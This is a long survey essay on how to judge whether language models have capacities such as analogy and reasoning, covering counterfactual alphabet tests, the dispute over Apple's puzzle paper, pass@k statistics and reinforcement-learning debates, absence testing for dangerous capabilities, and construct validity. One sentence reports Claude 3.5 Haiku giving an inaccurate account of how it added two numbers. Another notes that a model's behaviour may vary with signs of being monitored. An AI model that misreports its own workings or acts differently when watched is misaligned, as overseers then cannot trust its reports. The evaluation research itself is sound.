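In one type of puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, did better than the average student on most puzzles of this type. They concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy.

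GPT-3 might instead have relied on similar sequences in its training text. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) tested this with a reordered alphabet that began x y l k w b f z t n j. In this alphabet, if "x y l k" changes to "x y l w", then "f z t n" should change to "f z t j". GPT-3 did worse with the reordered alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version that moved 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger. On the hardest puzzles, both people and models did badly even with the ordinary alphabet.

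Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet adds an auxiliary demand, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Language models of the time were bad at counting items in lists. When GPT-4 could write and run short programs, it did about as well as people. It used the programs only to find the positions of letters, and nobody had told it to.

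This is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve unfamiliar analogies under better conditions. It is weaker evidence that counting had been the obstacle, because GPT-4 had to give only its answer when it couldn't use programs, but could reason at length first when it could. That reasoning might have helped by itself. Testing the model with written reasoning but no programs would separate the two explanations. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, so they could do at least the simplest kind of search.

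Counting letters also can't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used grids of digits with one missing entry, which was originally always at the bottom right. They then moved the gap, or replaced the digits with symbols:

| | Original puzzles | Gap moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

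GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine trials of a separate check, so it probably understood the layout. It may have struggled because it had to answer immediately, or because it was used to continuing a text from its end. But until someone tests those explanations, these difficulties count against the flexibility of its reasoning, at least when it answers without first working through the problem.

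Some later models had similar trouble. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compared adults, children aged seven to nine and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The adults and children could transfer their analogy solving from the ordinary alphabet to Greek letters and a list of symbols, but the models did not do so reliably.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of reasoning before answering, also struggled with a harder set of pattern puzzles. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6% to 17.0% accuracy, and DeepSeek-R1 from 80.6% to 23.2% (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025, *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*). o3-mini wrote 3.4 times as much reasoning on the harder puzzles, which makes a simple shortage of computation a less likely explanation. However, the harder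 puzzles had longer patterns, a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the solver was seeing. Coping with unreliable information is arguably a different capacity from recognising a pattern, so we cannot tell how much of the drop came from weaker analogical reasoning.

### Apple's puzzles

A dispute about reasoning models drew wide press coverage in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested these models on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so five disks take at least 31 and eight take at least 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat,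 and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time. But as the puzzles grew, every model's accuracy eventually fell to nearly zero, and for the Tower of Hanoi the fall began at about seven or eight disks. As the models neared this point, they started to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them a method for solving the puzzle made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning did not generalise beyond a certain level of complexity.

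Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' reported failures to the tests. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, which makes them impossible to solve, yet the researchers marked the models as failing them. Full solutions to the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles exceeded the 64,000-token limit. At about ten tokens a move, 13 disks need roughly 82,000 tokens. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

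The objection about impossible puzzles is clearly right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles from a later version of their paper, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. But running out of tokens does not explain the failures with eight disks, because a solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. The models typically made their first illegal or mistaken move around move 40, long before they could have run out.

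The programs don't settle the matter either. The solution to the Tower of Hanoi appears in many programming textbooks, so a model may have memorised it. Writing a program is also a different capacity from carrying out its steps, which the models in the Apple study failed to do even when the prompt contained the method.

Small slips could explain part of the collapse. A model that made each move correctly 99% of the time would finish 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles and 8% of eight-disk puzzles. A score near zero is therefore compatible with knowing the method and nearly always applying it correctly. To test whether random choices between tokens were to blame, Shojaee and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token. It still failed with eight disks, which rules out random choices as the main cause but not other kinds of slip. They did not ask people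 to write out the 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle without disks to look at, and many people would surely make a mistake.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation about length. They asked a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still struggled at around eight disks. They then had two copies of the model take turns to try to improve performance, but the copies began to struggle at four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth without making progress. Taking turns had apparently added a new demand, coordination between the copies.

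On River Crossing, the models in the Apple study mostly failed with three or more pairs, but Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and even solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, probably because very few sequences of moves solve those puzzles. The earlier failure with three pairs therefore reflected the particular models and test conditions, rather than a limit on all reasoning models.

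The failure on the Tower of Hanoi is better evidence of a real weakness, because it remained after Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ruled out the most obvious other explanation. It suggests that reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures by hand. It does not support the broader claim that they had reached a fundamental barrier to reasoning, and AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics.

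### When excuses become unfalsifiable

Someone determined to defend the claim that a model has a capacity can think of a demand that might have caused almost any failure. If we always accepted such excuses, no failure could count against a capacity, and saying that a model had the capacity would tell us nothing about what it would do. Jaster's objection to defining ability as success when "nothing interferes" applies here, because nobody can list in advance everything that might interfere.

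In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) suggest using inference to the best explanation to decide whether a system has a capacity. They imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. This pattern would be hard to explain if she understood arithmetic, but it would make sense if her tutor reused questions and she had memorised the answers. Similarly, a model's failure should lower our confidence that it has a capacity only if we have no equally good explanation of its whole pattern of results in which it does have the capacity.

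Their example of a good excuse is the difficulty language models had counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. The failure then resembles poor eyesight more than an inability to count. An evaluator can test this by putting spaces between the letters, which usually makes each letter a separate token. If the model still miscounts, and also miscounts the apples in a short shopping list, tokenization is no longer a good excuse.

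People's mistakes can also suggest explanations for a model's. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models gave this answer even when the story said the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to the way many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built it. Nobody concludes from this that people can't understand questions. Still, most people would correct themselves if asked who built the Ark. If a model kept giving the wrong answer after a similar hint, that would be stronger evidence that it didn't understand the question.

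Millière and Rathkopf offer a general test of whether a demand is auxiliary. They ask whether the cause of a failure lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes or in some other part. This is the right question, but answering it usually requires looking inside the model. An evaluator who can only observe behaviour can take an excuse seriously if it meets these conditions:

- Removing the suspected demand restores success, without doing the part of the task that the capacity is supposed to do.
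- The same demand causes trouble in other tasks that do not require the capacity.
- The people who propose the excuse can say what result would prove it wrong.

The counting explanation for the shuffled alphabet meets this standard fairly well. The programs found only the letters' positions, so GPT-4 still had to work out the analogy, and models had trouble counting in other tasks too. The explanation that models run out of space on the Tower of Hanoi made a clear prediction, which was wrong for eight disks.

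A lack of computation does not excuse every failure. With enough time, a program that tried every possible sequence of moves would solve any of Apple's puzzles without being any good at planning. A claim that a model can solve a problem should therefore include how much computation it needs, and that amount should be realistic for the intended use.

Failures are strong evidence against a capacity when the model fails on easy cases, has enough time and suitable tools, and shows in other answers that it understood the question. The evidence is stronger if its mistakes are the ones a rival explanation predicts. If a model made the mistake about the transparent bag of popcorn in many similar stories, while correctly saying what the character could see, the best explanation would be that it was repeating a familiar answer.

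Even a good explanation for a model's failure may not help the people who use the model. If a model misses dangerous drug combinations because of auxiliary demands, and the same demands are present in every letter it edits for a hospital, the hospital gains little from knowing the cause.

### Block's lookup table

Grzankowski and colleagues also ask which differences from people should count against a model. For example, people often feel uncomfortable when they see evidence against their beliefs, but it is far from obvious that a system without this discomfort would have no beliefs. Mechanistic chauvinism likewise takes for granted that a model lacks a capacity if its method differs from ours. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a language model that adds by a general method that people don't use. They say that it can add, because its method works on new sums. In their view, a model that relied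 on an enormous table of memorised sums could not add, because it couldn't answer a sum outside the table.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had put every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour in a table. When a judge types a sentence, the machine looks up a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks up a conversation that begins with all three lines, and it repeats this until the hour is over. The machine would pass an hour-long version of Turing's test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster and that all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

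The machine would run out of replies after an hour, but that limit does not show that it lacks flexibility. The programmers could make the table long enough for a lifetime, and people do not talk forever either. Within the limit, the table already covers every conversation, so there are no new cases on which to measure the machine's flexibility. Block's objection must therefore be to how the machine works.

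Whether the objection succeeds depends on the capacity. Harding and Sharadin say that Kevin could detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase, and by the same reasoning Block's machine can hold a conversation for as long as its table has entries. But a capacity such as reasoning involves working something out from something else. The machine only looks things up, so it doesn't reason, however good its answers are.

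Nobody could build the machine. Suppose the judge types 100 words in an hour and could sensibly choose among ten words at each point. The table would need at least 10<sup>100</sup> entries, but the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Similar arithmetic applies to real models. There are about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many for a model with a trillion parameters to store separately. If such a model reliably added randomly chosen pairs of this size without a calculator, we could infer from its answers and its size that it was not using only a table of memorised sums.

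### How networks add

The rotation method is not the only way that small networks add hours on a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* describes another, the "pizza" method, which roughly works by finding the midpoint between two numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and so does the midpoint between 9 and 5. Both pairs add up to 14, which is 2 on the clock. Pairs with the same total have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can tell the total from the line. (It needs something more for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre itself.)

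A person would probably add 8 and 6 and then subtract 12. The networks use circles instead, but they give the right answers to sums that were not in their training data, so it would be strange to deny that they can do modular addition.

It is also hard to say when two methods are the same. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the rotation and pizza methods are both versions of one more abstract method, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and of 1 when divided by 4, it must be 5. In the networks, several groups of neurons each narrow down the answer in a similar but approximate way. Anyone who requires a model to use the human method therefore has to say how detailed the comparison should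 be. Millière and Rathkopf add that if the definition of a capacity includes the physical material that carries it out, no computer could have the capacity, whatever experiments showed.

Large language models also add in unfamiliar ways. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the usual method of carrying the one. It could add the numbers, even though its explanation was poor evidence of how it did so.

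*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2026) uses such findings to distinguish three levels of understanding. At the first level, a network links the different ways one thing can appear, such as a bridge's name and descriptions of it. At the second, it connects facts about the world and tracks changes, such as the changing positions of pieces on an Othello board. At the third, it has a compact mechanism that captures the principle behind many facts, so it no longer needs to memorise them one by one. The networks that learned modular addition moved from memorised sums to a mechanism of this third kind.

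Beckmann and Queloz also stress that models differ from people in using many mechanisms in parallel. A language model may have a general method for some sums and shortcuts for others. "Does it understand addition?" may then have no single answer, and evaluators would learn more by finding out which mechanism the model uses for which sums.

### Measuring a capacity without knowing the mechanism

Many researchers would object that none of this is necessary for measuring a capacity. Psychologists measured how many digits people could remember long before anyone knew much about how the brain stores them, and a shop can test whether a till adds prices correctly without opening it. Harding and Sharadin's protocol and Prunty and colleagues' profiles both rely on behaviour.

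Looking inside a network can also mislead. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers may find a feature or circuit that contributes little to what the network does. To show that a mechanism matters, researchers have to change or remove it and check whether the network's answers change, as Nanda and colleagues did. So claims about mechanisms also depend on behavioural evidence.

The objection is right that behaviour is enough when evaluators can test a good sample of the cases that matter, but knowledge of the mechanism is more useful when they can't. Programs that beat the best human players at Go had a weakness that opponents could exploit with an unusual strategy, and ordinary games had given little sign of it. Researchers might have found the weakness sooner if they had known how the programs judged positions.

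Some critics go further and discount behaviour as evidence. People readily see minds in machines, as they did with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, examines a rule of thumb he finds in the work of several such critics. Under this rule, passing a behavioural test is no evidence of a general cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think it is. The reason might be, for example, that the system's words are connected to the things they refer to.

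Rushing writes *H* for the claim that a system has the ability, *E* for passing the test and *A* for having the feature. He interprets the rule as four conditions on how probable these should seem to us:

1. P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*). By itself, a pass tells us nothing about the ability.
2. P(*H* | *E*, *A*) > P(*H* | *A*). If the system has the feature, a pass makes the ability more likely.
3. P(*H* | not *E*, not *A*) < P(*H* | not *A*). If it lacks the feature, a failure makes the ability less likely.
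4. P(*H* | *E*, *A*) > P(*H* | *E*). Among systems that pass, those with the feature are more likely to have the ability.

He proves that anyone who accepts all four must also accept that P(*A* | not *E*) > P(*A* | *E*), which means that the system is more likely to have the special feature if it fails the test than if it passes. This is absurd, because the feature was supposed to help explain success.

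Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose the chance that a system understands language is as follows:

| | Has the feature | Lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 90% | 20% |
| Fails the test | 60% | 10% |

The first condition requires that systems that pass and systems that fail be equally likely overall to understand language. Both figures in the top row are higher than the ones below them, so the rows can have the same average only if the feature is more common among the systems that fail. If 20% of the systems that pass have the feature, the top row averages 34%. For the bottom row to average the same, 48% of the systems that fail must have it.

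A critic could soften the rule and say that passing a test is only very weak evidence. Rushing replies that this leads either to the same problem or to the belief that sophisticated behaviour is very common. A critic could also be certain from the start that language models lack the feature and that the ability requires it. Rushing's argument would not apply to this critic, because no test result could change their mind, but they would need a separate argument for that certainty.

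The argument shows that a general rule against behavioural evidence is a mistake, but not how strong the evidence from a particular test is. Evaluators can address a weakness in a test, such as contamination, without first settling what kind of mechanism an intelligent system must have.

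## How much evidence supports a claim that a model has a capacity

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Suppose it succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts, and the result of one attempt does not affect the others. The chance of one failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *k* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. This gives two formulas:

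P(at least one success in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

P(success in all *k* attempts) = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 8 | At least one success in 128 | Success in all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 92% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.6% | almost 100% | 0.4% |
| 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 92% |

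A model that solves a problem on only 2% of its attempts will probably solve it at least once in 128 attempts. A model that is right 90% of the time has less than an even chance of being right eight times in a row. The first model could be useful to a programmer whose software tests every attempt automatically, because she needs only one that works. Neither would suit a company that wants a model to pay eight invoices a day without supervision.

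Researchers call the first quantity pass@*k* and usually average it over a benchmark. Two models with the same single-attempt average can perform very differently over several attempts. One model might always solve half the questions and never solve the rest, while another has an even chance on every question. Both score 50% with one attempt per question, but with eight attempts the first still scores 50% and the second scores 99.6%. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore define a capability by the success rate on each problem in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026).

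### What reinforcement learning adds

In 2025 these formulas became central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method developers use to train models to reason. A model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Models score higher afterwards, but researchers disagree about whether they have gained new capacities or become more reliable at using old ones.

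Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models had become better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had lost some of the rarer ones.

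A base model with 128 attempts might reach some answers by luck. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the working for 25 school problems that the base model rarely solved and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming tasks, where guesswork almost never passes the tests. When a small model instead learned from solutions written by a stronger model, it beat the base model at every number of attempts.

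Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that lucky answers had distorted the comparison. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its base version at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Another language model judged the reasoning and may have made mistakes, although the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

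Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. For example, if half of a model's attempts use correct reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half use bad reasoning and reach it 20% of the time, the overall success rate is 55%. Attempts with correct reasoning therefore receive a higher reward than the overall average, on average, so training makes them more common.

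Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer a different explanation for the base models' advantage. Training typically allows eight attempts per problem. If at least one is right, the model would almost certainly already solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can barely raise the score for 256 attempts, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the later rounds of training raised the average first-attempt score on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score for 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

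Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, though a larger number stopped being solvable. When they trained the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, its score for 256 attempts rose above the base model's on two benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that such problems provide no successful attempt for training to reinforce, but the model still learned from them because training made its failed attempts less likely.

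Wang and colleagues show how greater reliability on small steps can produce success on tasks that had seemed impossible. If a problem has five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. Raising the success rate on each step to 70% increases this to 17%. Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Multiplying the models' success rates on the separate steps gave a good prediction of their success on whole problems.

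Wang and colleagues count a model as lacking a capability if its success rate is below about 2.3% and as having it if the rate is at least 12.5%. By that standard, the model in their five-step example gains a capability. But even at a success rate of 0.24%, it would have about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so a different threshold would give a different answer.

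The same scores can be interpreted in different ways. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small model through training. Its first-attempt score on school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its score for 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Yue and colleagues' method would count this as a slight expansion of what the model can solve. But Bangera and Gupta conclude that training only made the model better at using what it already knew, partly because the model's internal signals of reasoning mistakes did not become clearer.

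Much of this dispute is about how often a model must succeed before we say it can do something. Someone who can check 256 answers could already use the base model's rare successes, but someone who needs the first answer to be right gains something new from the training. The experiments suggest that training mainly makes existing capacities more reliable, though it can also enable a model to solve some new problems and make it unable to solve others. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that learning hard problems can extend the range of problems a model solves, while forgetting easy ones hides the gain. Most of the evidence comes from fairly small open models, so it doesn't settle what the largest training runs do.

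### Rare successes that are hard to fake

A low success rate can still be strong evidence of a capacity. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt (Zvi Mowshowitz, "New Math from OpenAI", October 2026). The model solved or made progress on 372 of them (Retraction Watch, "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...", October 2026), or about 9%.

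What matters here is how likely a success would be if the model lacked the capacity:

strength of the evidence = P(success | has the capacity) ÷ P(success | lacks the capacity)

On a false-belief question with two options, a model that tracks beliefs might be right 95% of the time and a guesser 50% of the time. One right answer therefore favours the capacity by a factor of only 1.9. Suppose instead that a capable model proves 9% of a set of new theorems, and a model without the capacity would produce a correct proof by chance once in a million attempts. One correct proof then favours the capacity by a factor of 90,000.

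The 372 results are excellent evidence that the model can make progress on many different research problems. The 9% figure is an average, so the model's chance with any particular problem may be higher or lower, and with some problems it may be zero. We therefore can't put 9% into the formula for repeated attempts to predict what would happen if OpenAI ran the model ten more times on each problem.

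Rare successes are most useful when people can easily recognise them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (Xena Project, November 2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Such code lets a mathematician ignore the failed attempts. A doctor with a hundred different diagnoses can't ignore the wrong ones without a way to tell which one is right.

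### How to argue that a capacity is absent

Evaluators often want to show that a model can't do something dangerous. If it fails in all of 300 independent trials, they still can't conclude that its success rate is zero. They can work out the highest rate at which 300 failures in a row would have a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

If a model fails all 300 trials of a task, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials. A single success in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

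A limit of 1% on the success rate may not be reassuring. At that rate, a malicious user with 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the chance below 5% for someone who makes 1,000 attempts, the success rate would have to be below about 0.005%. Evaluators would need about 58,000 trials without a success to show that it is that low.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, recommend choosing the highest acceptable success rate in advance and then testing whether the model's true rate is below it. Evaluators can review the results as they come in and stop once the evidence is sufficient, which takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Testing many capabilities takes more trials per capability, because each test is another chance to clear a model wrongly. An evaluator who tests 20 capabilities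 and wants 95% confidence in all the results together would need about 600 trials without a success for each, instead of 300.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability had too little data to support the accompanying policy claims.

Three hundred rewordings of one question provide less evidence than 300 independent questions. The result also applies only to the prompts, tools and time limits tested, so a model that fails might still succeed with better tools or further training. If the model refused every request, the trials would reveal little about its ability, and Harding and Sharadin's protocol would discard them.

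### Capacities as dispositions

A success rate always belongs to particular conditions, which raises the question of what a capacity is apart from them. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that capacities are dispositions, like fragility. A wine glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough. To measure its fragility, we would find out how the chance of breaking changes with the force of the blow. Voudouris and colleagues propose to measure AI systems in the same way, by estimating the function

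*p*(*v* | π, θ)

Here *v* is the behaviour of interest, such as giving the right answer, π stands for the features of the situation that affect that behaviour, and θ stands for the relevant properties of the system. A capability is a disposition that varies with the demands of a task, while a propensity is one that varies with incentives, such as signs that someone is monitoring the system.

Their example is arithmetic. An evaluator first guesses which features make a calculation harder, perhaps the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. She then varies each feature while keeping the model the same, and records how often it answers correctly. Accuracy might fall slowly as numbers get longer but drop sharply after the fourth step. She could summarise this result as the largest number of steps the model handles reliably. She doesn't need to know how the model calculates,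 but she must define the features before testing. If she labelled questions as hard because the model failed them, she could not use their difficulty to explain the failures.

This account fits well with Jaster's success view. Averaging the function over the situations relevant to a purpose gives something close to her modal success rate. The function contains more information than the average, because users with different purposes can each use it to work out the rate that matters to them. Treating the absence of a reminder as a feature of the situation can also bring aptness into the same measurement. Voudouris and colleagues do not discuss this case, but they allow for features other than demands and incentives.

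They also hope to use such measurements where direct tests would be unethical. Engineers can estimate a material's strength without breaking it, and evaluators might similarly study harmless tasks that share the relevant features of dangerous ones. This is risky if performance can collapse suddenly, as Lucie-7B's did on sums just beyond 30 digits.

The account's main weakness is that nobody has a good theory of which features matter for most capacities. Counting digits is easy, but we know much less about what makes one moral problem harder than another. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the situation to early thermometry, when scientists made useful thermometers despite mistaken theories of heat.

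### Averages, item response theory and demand scales

Voudouris and colleagues compare an average score to measuring the temperature of tea by dipping eight things into the cup and counting how many react. The eight include unlabelled thermometers with one mark each, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five react, so the person measuring reports a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would produce more reactions, but the percentage also depends on which things she chose. A score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark likewise depends on which questions its designers chose, so the score is a useful guide only if those questions are a fair sample of the ones the model will face.

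Item response theory estimates a model's ability and each question's difficulty together, so it uses more information than an average score. But in most AI research, a question counts as difficult because many models failed it. This doesn't explain why it is difficult, and two questions with the same rating could be hard for unrelated reasons. The estimates can also shift when researchers add stronger models to the comparison, even though the models already in it have not changed. Voudouris and colleagues accept the method when an independent theory predicts how difficult the questions are.

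Demand scales are meant to provide such independent ratings. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 sets of rules for rating what a question requires, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. A language model applied the rules to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Prunty and colleagues' workplace profiles, described earlier, use ratings of this kind. If a model's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model is predicted to fail because the question demands level 4 on the second ability and the model is at level 2.

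Some of the scales rate features of a question that can make a test misleading. One rates how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. Another rates the amount of work, since a question that is marked correct only if ten easy sums are all right is harder than one easy sum but takes no more skill at arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues also found that many benchmarks require abilities other than the one they are supposed to measure, or lack questions at some levels of difficulty.

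The ratings do not depend on which models take the test, so adding a new model leaves the others' profiles unchanged. The ratings also predicted success on individual questions better than standard methods did, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. The rules draw on ideas about human abilities, and a question that people find demanding might be easy for a model. Good predictions on new tasks are the best evidence that the scales measure something relevant to models too.

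### Does the test measure the right thing?

A precise and repeatable score is of little use if the test lacks construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Just over half presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

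Bean and colleagues give an example of how a sensible test can mislead. Some mathematics competitions do not allow calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark that reuses the questions will contain the same easy numbers, and good results on it would not predict how well a model handles awkward ones. They recommend defining the capacity precisely, sampling questions that represent its whole range, and separately testing any other skills the questions require, such as following a format. Their review covers papers published up to 2024, so it may not describe the best current tests.

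Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what establishes construct validity. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the nomological account in 1955. It holds that a term such as "reasoning" gets its meaning from a network of relations to other capacities and to observable tasks. In a standard theory of human abilities, reasoning involves continuing sequences, drawing logical conclusions and planning, and is related to working memory. A reasoning test should produce results that fit this pattern. If it doesn't, either the test or the theory is flawed.

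Freiesleben (2026) defends this account for language models in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. He compares it with a causal account, which requires that the capacity exists in the system and causes the differences in scores. He thinks this requirement is too strict, because researchers have so far found internal mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviours such as addition. He also thinks starting from the human network keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to how people will understand the word.

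Patterns in human test scores may not carry over to language models. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so two tests can produce similar rankings without measuring related capacities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that standard methods for extracting capacities from many scores often measure model size instead. He proposes a statistical model in which size affects capacities, and scores depend on capacities and some measurement error. Without correcting for size, a correlation between a reasoning test and a memory test is weak evidence that either test is valid.

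The argument-based account starts from the claim that somebody wants to make. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express it as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, which means that a measurement *M* supports an inference *I* only together with further assumptions *A*. They recommend four steps:

1. State the inference exactly.
2. List the assumptions it needs.
3. Collect evidence for and against each assumption.
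4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

Even using a test score to predict how a model will do on future questions of the same kind requires assumptions. It is enough, for example, that the test questions are numerous, separate from the training data, and randomly sampled from that kind of question. Applying the score to a different kind of question, or to a broad capacity such as reasoning, requires further evidence.

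Freiesleben objects that this approach says too little about what a capacity is. The objection is a problem for "reasoning" or "morality", where people can agree on the evidence and still mean different things by the word. It matters less for narrow capacities, such as recognising dangerous pairs of drugs, which we can define by listing the pairs. The argument-based approach is also compatible with nomological networks. Freiesleben notes that Michael Kane, one of the approach's leading defenders, relies on these networks for theoretical capacities.

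### One set of answers, several conclusions

Evaluators can reach different conclusions from the same answers because they have different theories of capability. *Position* shows this with seven small open models and eight tasks. One of the models, a Qwen model, was equally accurate at deciding whether any of five words belongs to a category and at recognising sarcasm. Item response theory gave it a lower ability score for sarcasm because those questions were easier.

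Estimates of separate skills differed more sharply between methods. Several models did badly at recommending films similar to those on a list. One method rested on the assumption that this task required social reasoning, so the models scored low on that skill. Another rested on the assumption that the task also required world knowledge, so many of the failures were attributed to missing knowledge and the models' estimated social reasoning was much higher.

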